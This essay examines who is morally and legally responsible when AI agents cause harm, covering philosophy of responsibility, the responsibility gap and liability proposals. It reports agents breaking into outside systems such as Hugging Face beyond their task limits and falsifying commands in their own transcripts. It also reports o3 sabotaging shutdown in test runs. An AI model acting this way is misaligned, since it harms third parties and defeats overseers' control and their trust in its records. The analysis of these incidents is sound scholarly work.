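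To decide whether the harm was foreseeable, the court would look at what the system could predict. If the system's logs contained a warning that an action was risky, the developer could not easily call the result unforeseeable, just as a drug company cannot ignore its own clinical data. Mukherjee and Chang would also count knowledge contained in the training data. The court would judge whether the company took enough care by looking at the system's safety design, using reasoning much like the Learned Hand test.

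A court would treat an operator's ban as part of the safety design and could compare it with the system's other incentives. For example, Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training the exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure. A claimant could argue that this decision taught the model to keep going when it should stop, and that a sentence in a prompt was never likely to outweigh that training. The decision would be useful evidence of carelessness, and might even show recklessness if staff had known about the danger and ignored it.

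Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the encoded will of its creators. Their method is weakest when a system departs from its instructions, because it then pursues a goal in a way that its creators did not choose and may have tried to prevent. Claude's conduct, for example, would not show that anyone at Anthropic wanted it to break into a security firm's database. Inferring the creators' intention from the system's conduct would assume what the claimant has to prove.

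Evidence of foresight also has limits. A model trained on much of the internet has processed many descriptions of hacking, so if training data counted as the developer's knowledge, every developer would have foreseen almost everything. Log entries are more specific, but an agent in the Hugging Face attack might note that an action was out of scope only moments before taking it, when no human was reading the log. Mukherjee and Chang say such evidence establishes constructive knowledge, meaning what the developer should have known. That is usually enough for negligence, but a statute that punishes "knowingly" causing access normally requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

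### An offence of reckless release

These methods can make an unintended break-in intentional only by changing what intention means. A legislature could instead create an offence that does not require intention. Mishcon de Reya asks whether releasing a system capable of real-world cyber harm should be a crime when the person responsible was negligent or reckless.

Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly causing a catastrophe by releasing poison gas, radioactive material or another destructive force is a felony, even if the defendant did not intend the release. A similar offence for AI could require proof that the defendant knew the system could break into computers, consciously ignored a substantial risk that it would attack an outsider, and thereby caused an attack. An operator's ban on such attacks would count in the operator's favour if the ban was a serious attempt to control that risk.

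Security researchers would have reason to worry about an offence based on recklessness, since they sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is. The offence could exempt tests that the developer had properly isolated and monitored. But if recklessness were the only fault standard, a company that never examined its agents' behaviour could argue that it had not consciously ignored any risk, which would give companies a reason not to check.

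Britain's Bribery Act 2010 suggests a way round that. Under section 7, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A comparable offence for AI agents would require the company to show that it had tried to prevent break-ins. Parliament could not simply copy the wording, because section 7 depends on a person having committed bribery. The new offence would have to define the agent's act by what happened to the victim's computer, without reference to what the agent knew or intended.

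## Does an AI system meet the conditions for being responsible?

A legislature can define an offence without mentioning what an AI agent knew or intended, but that does not settle whether the agent deserves blame. Here, moral responsibility is what makes blame or praise deserved. Most philosophical accounts of it include some version of five conditions. The act has to come from the agent itself, and the agent has to control it, know what it is doing, be able to respond to reasons for acting differently, and be able to answer for the act afterwards.

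P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from the practice of blaming. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if they did it by accident, but you will resent it far more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and indignation "reactive attitudes", and held that they respond to the good or ill will people show one another. People give up resentment for two kinds of reason. An excuse, such as "she was pushed", removes the blame for one act. An exemption applies to someone who cannot take part in ordinary moral relations, such as a small child. Others then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and consider how to manage, treat or train that person.

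Developers already take the objective attitude toward their models. When Anthropic learned what Mythos 5 had done, for example, it looked for the cause in the model's training. Philosophers disagree about whether anything beyond that attitude would be appropriate. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides them into two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could have the capacities moral agency requires. The other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

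### Goals and intentions

An act comes from an agent, in the sense that matters for responsibility, when it results from the agent's own aims. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent without mentioning feelings, as something that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

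The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing for this kind of agency by treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and seeing whether that predicts its behaviour. A volcano fails the test because physics predicts its behaviour better. List considers passing the test good evidence of agency, but not the same thing as being an agent.

AI agents do well on Dennett's test. If an observer had assumed that the agents in OpenAI's security test wanted a good score and believed that a scorer would reject cheats, the observer could have guessed that they would try to find out how the scorer worked. The observer could not have guessed this from a list of the model's parameters. AI agents have intentions in this thin sense. But their intentions seem less stable than a person's, since a reminder of the task's limits lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns.

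Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this thin sense is not enough. A map's symbols have meaning only because people use them that way, and Keshet regards a language model's apparent beliefs and aims as "derived" in the same way. On this view, responsibility requires an agent that owns its commitments, whereas a model turns inputs into probabilities and then picks an output partly at random. Keshet is right that randomness does not make a model more responsible, just as rolling a die to decide does not make a person freer. It is harder to show that a system described by probabilities cannot also have commitments, since one could also describe every neuron in a human brain without mentioning commitments. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, make roughly this objection. Keshet rejects functionalism, and more evidence about behaviour will not settle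 the dispute, because both sides can accept the same evidence.

### Control and knowledge

Most of the agents in the summer's incidents had control in the everyday sense. Nobody forced them to attack, and they could have reported that the task was impossible. The early version of Opus 4.6 is an exception, because it kept trying to abandon its task but a set-up error prevented it. A person in that position would have a partial excuse, though being unable to quit a task does not fully excuse breaking into other systems.

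List's knowledge condition requires that the agent have the information it needs to judge its choices morally, or at least reasonable access to it. Reasonable access matters for Opus 4.7, which treated itself as authorised to test a real company but conceded, when asked, that nobody had authorised it. A human contractor who could have discovered the same mistake by asking whether anyone had authorised the test would be to blame for not asking.

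Mythos 5 is a stranger case, because its reasoning almost never acknowledged that the evidence was real, although separate copies of the model mostly recognised that it was. The model had the information and was capable of interpreting it, but whether it knew the evidence was real is an open question.

### Sensitivity to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of how control and reasons are related. They hold people responsible for acts that come from their own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism, meaning the process that actually produced the act. The mechanism must be receptive, which means that it recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. A clever animal fails this test because it does not recognise moral reasons. The mechanism must also be reactive, which means that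 in at least some circumstances a sufficient reason would lead it to produce a different act. Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity, because weak-willed people see why they should stop and are still to blame when they don't.

Applying this account means holding the mechanism fixed, changing the reasons and asking what would happen. With people this is a thought experiment, but Anthropic came close to doing it with its replays. An operator's ban stopped Opus 4.7, and a flat statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route, so both models were reactive to something.

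Their receptivity to reasons was less consistent. When Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real, its reasoning mentioned that possibility far more often, but its behavior hardly changed. Fischer and Ravizza could treat that as ordinary weakness of will. But the reminder of the task's limits lost much of its force when it came three turns earlier, which does not fit an understandable pattern.

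It is also unclear whether the models were responding to *moral* reasons. Responding to a ban doesn't show that they were, since dogs also respond to orders. The statement about the live host is a better candidate for a moral reason because it bears on who might get hurt, but Mythos 5 may have treated it only as a sign that the host was outside the exercise. A clearer test would vary the harm to strangers while keeping the operator's permission the same.

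A model can answer ethical questions well without meeting the conditions for being responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence in what a model writes from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. When people rate a model's ethical advice, they are judging its text, which may not match its conduct. As the incidents show, a model can describe an act as out of scope and then carry it out.

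### Answering for the act

List uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's term "conversable" for agents that others can challenge with reasons and that can justify themselves or change course in response. Language models are far better at this kind of conversation than any earlier machine, but their explanations of what happened can be unreliable, as the Replit agent's talk of panic and Mythos 5's inconsistent answers showed.

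Humans also give false explanations in good faith. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality. Unreliable self-knowledge alone therefore cannot disqualify AI systems from being responsible unless it also disqualifies humans.

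A more distinctive difficulty is that the session that acted may have ended before anyone can question it. A new session can read the transcript, but it is explaining what another run of the model did. A rebuke has no effect on later sessions unless someone stores it where they will read it, or the developer retrains the model. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on a theory in which commitments exist because members of a community keep track of what each has undertaken and hold one another to it. A short-lived session cannot participate well in that practice. This may be why Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, concentrate on long-running agents that remember past interactions and adapt. They regard responsibility as something a community confers for practical reasons, without first settling whether the system is conscious.

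### Whether blame requires feelings

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thinks an AI system must have feelings to be responsible. Holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fit object of punishment or reward, so punishing them must at least be conceivable. Sparrow imagines docking a robot's wages, restraining it, sending electric shocks through its sensors and destroying it. None of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered, and its suffering would have to be the kind that moves people. If the robot later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel they had seriously wronged it.

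The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment objection" to using such machines in war. The objection depends on the claim that only something that can suffer can be blamed. Companies are a possible counterexample, since people blame an oil company for a spill, and courts fine it, although the company has no feelings of its own. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument has to say either that this blame is aimed at the company's staff or that it is a mistake.

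No published behaviour of an AI agent shows that it suffers, and it is hard to think of any text that would, because a model trained on human writing will generate sentences about regret whether or not it feels anything. There is therefore no good evidence that any current system can be blamed if blame requires experience. If blame requires only the right capacities, the evidence suggests that current agents have some of them but do not exercise them reliably.

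### What disobedience adds

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down the limits of their task and then exceeded them. This rules out the most natural excuse, ignorance of the limits, and is why disobedience looks like wrongdoing. A malfunction never does, because a part such as a worn brake does not represent the rule that the car should stop.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a system's record of obeying prohibitions also supports holding it responsible when it breaks one. A kleptomaniac who would steal even with a police officer watching is less to blame than a thief who would have waited. Similarly, a model that ignored every prohibition would appear to be malfunctioning, but one that usually complies shows that it can respond to prohibitions, so a particular breach looks more like a choice.

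Whether an agent disobeyed its operator is a separate question from whether it did something morally wrong, because moral wrongs are usually done to someone other than the operator. An agent ordered to hack a hospital would have to disobey to avoid doing wrong. Hugging Face's complaint would be just as strong if OpenAI had never written the rule. The breach is useful evidence of what the agent registered and could respond to, but the rule matters morally because of the people it protects.

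### Who formed the character

One objection is that people gave the model its goals. If Anthropic rewards a model in ways that teach it to keep going, blaming the model for keeping going seems like blaming a puppet. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom made a similar argument about humans. He described a man whom neuroscientists control directly, then one whom they programmed at birth, then one whom a strict community trained as a child, and finally an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Most people excuse the first man. Pereboom found no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concluded that the ordinary man is not responsible either.

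The usual reply is that having been formed by others cannot be enough to excuse anyone, since nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language, yet most people hold adults responsible. List compares an AI system's designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

The parental comparison is weaker than it looks for most of today's agents. Sparrow makes the same comparison but limits it to children who have left their parents' care. A model running on its developer's computers is more like a child still in that care, because the developer can retrain it, restrict its tools or withdraw it at any time. The comparison fits better when a model has been downloaded and runs on a stranger's machine.

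Nobody intended to give OpenAI's agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. The tendency seems to have been an unplanned result of training. The puppet comparison is therefore inaccurate, but the lack of intent doesn't make the tendency the system's own. Fischer and Ravizza add that people make a mechanism their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of blame for what it does. Children learn this over years of being praised and scolded. A model writing "I take full responsibility" is little evidence that anything similar has happened to it.

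### The responsibility gap

If the system is not responsible, perhaps nobody is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results. People are responsible for what they could control, so you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

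Learning machines do not fit this division because experience that neither party chose shapes their behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child. Matthias regards errors as an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error. He thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control, but he doubts that society will give up such machines.

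The fact that nobody could predict an act does not show that nobody is responsible for it. In a footnote, Matthias grants that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, which concedes much of what a critic wants. List also denies that unpredictability alone absolves a manufacturer. Developers now usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so they can test the same model that customers will use, which Matthias's lift designer could not do.

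Sparrow's version concerns an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. The programmers are not to blame if they were careful and warned the buyer. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as with long-range artillery, but unlike a shell, this weapon chooses its target. The machine cannot be punished. Sparrow believes that justice in war requires somebody who can answer for each death, as the least respect one owes an enemy, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

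He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to be fully to blame. Present AI agents fit that description fairly well. But the comparison weakens his conclusion about the commander. Few people would accept lack of control as an excuse from an officer who sent armed children into a village, since sending them was a large part of what he did wrong.

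Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates the problem of compensation from the problem of blame. He considers the compensation gap fixable, because strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund could pay the victims, but he thinks blame is a harder problem. He cites evidence that people readily see events as somebody's doing, that every known society punishes, and that people will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the person was. As robots cause more harm, he argues, people will look for a culprit. But a robot is not a proper target for punishment, and its makers are not either unless they were at least grossly negligent. Without such negligence, people will want to punish someone but have no legitimate target.

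Danaher's claim is partly a psychological prediction, and he does not argue that robots should be banned. He identifies a wish to punish that a payment from OpenAI could leave unsatisfied. But that wish does not show that anybody deserves punishment. If an engineer took every reasonable precaution, the victim's anger is a reason to explain what happened, but it does little to justify finding the engineer guilty.

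### Those who deny the gap

Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which List adopts, a responsibility gap requires that a "merely minimal agent", one that can act but cannot be responsible, does something; that nobody else is fully responsible for it; and that a normal human who had done it would have been. A normal human who had carried out the attack on Hugging Face would plainly have been responsible, and the AI system that did so is probably a merely minimal agent. But it is doubtful that nobody else is fully responsible, because people at OpenAI approved a restart after earlier signs of trouble.

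In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that being in command can itself give someone enough control to be responsible. A commander decides whether to send the weapon, much as an operator decides whether to give an AI agent hacking tools and internet access.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard objects that the pessimists treat responsibility as a single practice. It includes tracing an act to someone's character, demanding reasons for it and imposing sanctions, and if one of these fails, the others can still work. Hugging Face can demand an explanation from OpenAI's managers even if none of them deserves punishment. This reply works better for explanations than for guilt, and Danaher thinks guilt is what will be missing.

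In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks the pessimists to say more precisely when gaps occur and why they matter if they do. He considers the two main worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war, and finds neither compelling. His challenge is a good one, because if victims are compensated and companies have reason to take care, the remaining complaint is that a harm occurred for which no one deserves blame, and people already live with many such harms.

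The strongest argument against a responsibility gap in the summer's incidents is that people chose how capable an agent to run, what to connect it to and how closely to watch it. Someone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk can be to blame for the result even without foreseeing its details. This argument covers careless operators, but it doesn't cover cases in which the risk was reasonable and everyone involved was careful. In those cases, the choice is between Königs's view that nothing is missing and the view that the agent itself should answer for the result.

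### Companies as a precedent

List is the most careful defender of the second view. His example is the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found "the disease of sloppiness" throughout the company that ran it, yet nobody bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed appropriate. List argues that the company should have been held responsible for its own procedures, in addition to any responsibility individuals bore. He had already argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organisations can be responsible over and above their members.

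According to List, an entity can be responsible only if it has relevant knowledge, controls its choices, and can make moral judgements and act on them. The need to hold something responsible is not enough. A hurricane is not guilty of the damage it does, even when no human is responsible for that damage. A company can meet the conditions through its procedures, for example if it has an ethics committee whose decisions bind its managers. List sees no reason why electronic hardware should rule out the same capacities, although in 2021 he thought AI systems were still well short of them.

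Under List's proposal, regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems were fit to be held responsible, or if legal representatives took over full responsibility for them. Money or insurance would have to back either arrangement. List also supports an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one on an aircraft, which would let investigators reconstruct a decision. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified the commands in their own transcripts, which suggests that a system should not have access to its recorder.

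List acknowledges that the comparison with companies is weak in one respect. A company can respond to reasons because it contains people who can, and an AI system has no such members. List answers that different mechanisms could produce the same capacity. That may be true, but the example of companies then cannot show that a machine has the capacity. Companies also contain people who can feel ashamed, lose their jobs and vote to change the rules, so blaming a company can lead someone to act, whereas blaming a model has no effect until someone at the developer responds.

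*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous given the technical difficulties, and that regulators have other ways to check quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group plausibly fills a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. If a company is already responsible for its agent, the transfer adds little.

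### Letting people off

Many critics worry more about how people would use the idea that an AI system could deserve blame than about whether the idea is true. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a Vatican meeting on AI that machines are tools, not persons (Pope Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims "to confront a faceless entity", according to the English text in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026).

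The Pope made two points. The first is that AI systems have no experiences and do not know from within what responsibility means, which is close to Sparrow's position and just as hard to test. The second concerns consequences and could be right even if the first were wrong. If a company could claim that its model was morally responsible, it would be tempted to do so to draw attention away from its own conduct. List shares this concern and wants to prevent anyone from escaping blame because "the algorithm did it".

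The reply is that blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. If a gang leader persuades a nineteen-year-old to rob a shop, people can blame both fully for the robbery. List similarly continues to consider the roles of the people who operate the system, authorise its use or design it. A responsible AI agent would be an additional wrongdoer, and a developer who had trained it badly would be no less to blame.

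That is convincing as moral philosophy, but sharing legal liability is riskier, because a victim could lose whatever share of the damages a court assigned to an AI system with no money. Public attention is also limited, so a news story about a machine that "went rogue" leaves less of it for the manager who approved the restart. Responsibility can be shared safely only if holding the system responsible never reduces the responsibility of the people involved.

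## How could the law make an AI system itself liable?

The law can make a defendant pay damages without deciding that the defendant deserves blame. In *McGuire v. Almy* (1937), a mentally ill woman hit her nurse with the leg of a piece of furniture. The highest court in Massachusetts held her liable for the injury, although few people would have blamed her. Courts can also order companies to pay damages without first deciding whether a company can feel guilty.

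An AI system's liability could work the same way. Courts would need a law allowing judgments against the system, assets to pay those judgments, and a sanction that works on software. One sentence in a statute could give the system the legal status, but someone would have to provide the assets, and nobody yet knows how well the sanctions would work.

In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. Doing so may be useful, as with companies, or the thing may have moral worth, as with human beings. Most proposals on liability rely on usefulness. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality today, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

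### Slaves, ships and companies

Under Roman law nobody could sue a slave in the ordinary way, yet many slaves ran businesses. An owner could set aside money or goods for the slave to trade with, a fund known as the *peculium*. If the business failed, creditors could sue the owner but normally recover no more than the fund was worth. But an owner who had ordered the deal owed the whole debt.

Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", in which an AI agent would have registered money or insurance to cover the damage it might do. Chesterman thinks long-discarded slave law is not the strongest case for the idea. That's fair, but the mechanism doesn't depend on slavery, and it doesn't require the agent to be a legal person, because the owner can still be the one who owes the money.

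When a slave stole or damaged property, Roman law required the owner to pay the victim or hand the slave over. Under a similar rule for AI systems, a victim would gain almost nothing from receiving a copy of a model that anyone can rent.

Maritime law comes closer to making a thing liable, because it lets a claimant sue the ship when its owners are abroad or hidden behind several companies. If the ship is arrested, the owners can free it by offering security for the claim.

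The US Supreme Court has held ships liable even when their owners were not at fault. In *Harmony v. United States* (1844), the captain of the brig *Malek Adhel* had attacked other vessels without his owners' knowledge. The Court upheld the government's seizure of the brig but let the owners keep the cargo. In *The China* (1868), it held a ship liable for a collision that a pilot had caused, even though the law had required the owners to take that pilot. English judges now tend to treat the owner as the real defendant in claims against ships.

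A ship is a good target for seizure because it is valuable and there is only one of it. Seizing one copy of an AI model costs its owner almost nothing if another copy can start work a minute later. A court would have to take away something scarcer, such as the agent's money, its computing power or its permission to operate.

A company can pay damages because it owns assets in its own name. It continues to exist even if everyone who works for it is replaced, and it can be liable even when nobody can tell which employee did the damage. These features make the company the most popular legal model for AI liability, although people ultimately make a company's decisions.

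### Electronic persons

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider new rules on robots. Its resolution listed options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register. Parliament suggested that, in the long run, "the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

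Chesterman considers this a publicity stunt like Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia. That is harsh, because the resolution gave more attention to insurance than to personhood. But the Parliament did not explain where an electronic person's money would come from if the insurance ran out, or when the robot should pay instead of its maker. Its suggested definition of a smart robot also required some physical body, so it would not have covered an agent like Replit's.

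In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics replied in an open letter to the Commission. They disputed the premise that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning machines, and blamed the idea on science fiction and an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that a robot whose legal status was modelled on that of a human being would acquire human rights, such as dignity and citizenship. If its status were modelled on that of a company or a trust, it would still need human beings to represent or manage it.

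The letter's account of robots' abilities is out of date, since agents now carry out long tasks without step-by-step supervision. Its point about companies holds up better, but it describes how companies work now and doesn't show that they couldn't work differently.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Mukherjee and Chang note that an expert group advising it recommended in 2019 that liability stay with existing persons. In 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems had no legal personality. Some academics still seek a compromise. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises the work of Joffrey Baeyaert, who would give AI systems limited recognition in particular fields and leave the ultimate liability with humans.

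In England, the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) revived the idea of legal personality for AI systems as a potentially radical way to fill gaps in liability. It made no proposal, and suggested that current systems might not be advanced enough to warrant the change.

### Which AI did it?

Before a court can hold an AI system liable, it has to decide what counts as one system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. You let your AI assistant speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, which consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because your network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The logs contain the name of an AI agent that nobody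 claims, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity ties an agent's act to a human, such as the person who set it to work. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can sanction the one that misbehaved.

Finding the human behind an AI agent is a familiar kind of problem, since banks already have to check who their customers are and the police trace anonymous accounts. It is harder with AI agents because they are so cheap to create and because anyone who might be liable has an interest in leaving no trail.

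Telling agents apart is a stranger task. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose neighbours always blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both sisters care only that one of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both, or they will agree that Anna should take the blame while Betty keeps the money. Whether to sanction one agent or several together therefore depends on whose goals the sanction would frustrate.

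For an AI agent, the unit held liable might be the model, a single session or a group of cooperating sessions. When OpenAI's agents shared a message board, deleting one would have barely affected the others' project. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also raises the problem of what happens after a system changes, such as whose legal obligations survive if somebody merges two systems.

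Experiments provide a little evidence about what models treat as themselves. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let a computer shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. It resisted less when the prompt mentioned shutting down "the machine" rather than the model, and several models resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is weak, because small changes in wording alter models' behaviour for many reasons.

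### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

To set one up, a person would register the company and disclose who owns it. The owner would then give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge. The manager could use the key to spend the company's money, sign contracts for it, and issue more limited keys to other agents. In the story about the home network, one copy of the assistant might receive a key that only lets it inspect the settings, while another might receive a key that lets it spend up to $100.

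A public register would list each company's keys and, if the law required it, the limits on each key. A shop could check within a fraction of a second whether an agent was allowed to place an order. Each signature would also leave a record that investigators could trace through the chain of keys to the company and its owner.

The company would be liable for anything an agent did using its keys. Here too, it could not use the frolic defence by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its task, because no such subordinate would exist in law.

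Arbel and colleagues would limit the owner's liability to what the owner had put into the company, as with an ordinary shareholder. Courts could still make owners pay more for underfunding the company, using it for fraud or mixing its money with their own. Owners and developers would also remain liable for their own carelessness.

This deals with finding the human, but to separate one AI agent from another, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the company would hold both. A manager that hands its main key to an agent with different goals may lose everything. Suppose one agent has to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants the same traveller to go to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look up taxis to the airport, but not buy plane tickets. Over time, companies whose agents have conflicting goals would run out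 of money, and the survivors would behave as if each had a single set of goals. Outsiders would not need to know how many agents a company contained.

The argument depends on the agents caring about the company's future. An agent set up to finish one job tonight has little reason to protect next year's budget. Eliminating badly run companies through bankruptcy is also slow, and one may injure several strangers before it fails. Another weakness, which Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, is that a human owner who doesn't share the agents' aims could take the assets out as dividends.

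The rule has a larger gap when an agent attacks strangers, because an agent needs a valid key to buy something but not to break into a server. Arbel and colleagues say that without the certificate the company has, in law, done nothing. Read literally, that would excuse the acts for which victims most need someone to be liable. The rule might also make the owner of a stolen key pay for what an agent did with it, and agents in last summer's incidents did use other people's credentials. A workable statute would need to attribute unsigned acts as well, perhaps by making hosting companies record which A-corp had bought the computing power an agent was using.

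Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents to act in public only through registered A-corps. Businesses would have to check the keys or risk sharing the liability.

Some of the necessary law already exists. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company statutes would let a founder write an agreement binding a company to do whatever an algorithm decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also discusses this idea. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argues that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly help criminals. Delaware requires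 company directors to be human, and Ohio's pending bill would also rule out AI directors. Idaho and Utah ban legal personhood for AI, but they might still allow an algorithm to run a company, since the legal person would be the company and not the AI.

### Bundles of duties for agents without owners

An A-corp always has a human owner. Leibo and colleagues are more concerned with agents whose owners have died or hide behind anonymous companies.

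Leibo and colleagues raise two objections to the seemingly simpler solution of requiring every agent to have a human sponsor. Sponsors die or disappear, and those who remain may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. The second problem comes from negligence law, and a legislature could fix it by making sponsors strictly liable, but the problem of sponsors who die or disappear is harder to solve.

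Their proposal resembles the bundle theory of personhood, since a legislature would choose only the rights and duties it needs. Leibo and colleagues call one such selection "sanctionability without suffrage". An agent might have to register, hold enough capital to cover the damage it could do, and answer in court, without gaining the right to vote or to keep running. The court could seize its money or cancel its registration, and lawful businesses would then refuse to deal with it.

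The obvious way for an AI agent to escape liability is to copy itself and obtain new credentials. People sometimes do something similar by closing a company that owes money and opening another with the same staff and equipment, which the British call a phoenix company, but an agent could do it far more easily. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways of discouraging this. A register could give each agent a permanent, non-transferable identity linked to a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. Or an agent could operate only as part of a recognised group, in which supervisors vouch for it and share some of the consequences. A new copy would then inherit its predecessor's reputation and might have trouble finding a group willing to take it.

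They would also have the providers of large models check these credentials before letting an agent use a model. That is promising for models that run on a few companies' computers. These checks would do nothing about an agent that runs a downloaded model on a rented server, which is the form an ownerless agent is most likely to take.

### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) addresses a different worry, that people will use obedient AI agents to commit crimes. It argues that developers should design agents that refuse to break the law even when their operators order them to. But the law imposes duties only on persons, and *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) points out that an AI agent with no legal duties can't break the law any more than a cow can.

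O'Keefe compares two solutions. The fictive approach tests whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Legislatures have already used it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that safety laws in California and New York cover risks from AI conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Under the actual approach, which O'Keefe prefers in some cases, a statute would place real duties on AI agents and make them "legal actors", without giving them rights.

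The fictive question is easy to answer when an agent breaks into a server, but harder when an agent has talked to hundreds of people at once or erased part of its own memory, because no human could have done the same. It also doesn't work for a law written only for AI, such as a ban on agents copying themselves without permission, because a human cannot break that law.

Giving AI systems actual legal duties could also make vicarious liability possible, which requires a wrong by the AI system itself. Breaking a legal duty would be such a wrong, and a legislature could make the operator liable for it. The system would still pay nothing. *Law-Following AI* does not claim that the ordinary rules on liability should change, so this would go beyond what the paper proposes.

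A victim would get much the same result under a statute that simply made commercial users liable for their AI systems, the reform Lim and Morgan want. Actual duties would matter more to developers, who would know what they had to train their models to obey. Training may not make that obedience reliable, however, because a model that bypasses an approval step when a task stalls could bypass a statute in the same way.

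### When the system should answer

The proposals give different answers about who pays and when.

| Proposal | What would be liable | Where the money would come from | When the AI system would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons (European Parliament) | The robot | Unclear; the same resolution suggested insurance and a fund | When a highly sophisticated robot causes damage |
| A-corp (Arbel and colleagues) | A company that AI agents run | The company's assets, and sometimes its owner's | Whenever the company's agents do harm, with people also liable for their own faults |
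| Bundles of duties (Leibo and colleagues) | A registered agent | Registered capital or insurance | Chiefly when nobody can find a responsible human |
| Legal duties (O'Keefe and colleagues) | The agent would owe the duty | The operator, if a statute passed the liability on | When the agent breaks its duty, though it would not pay |

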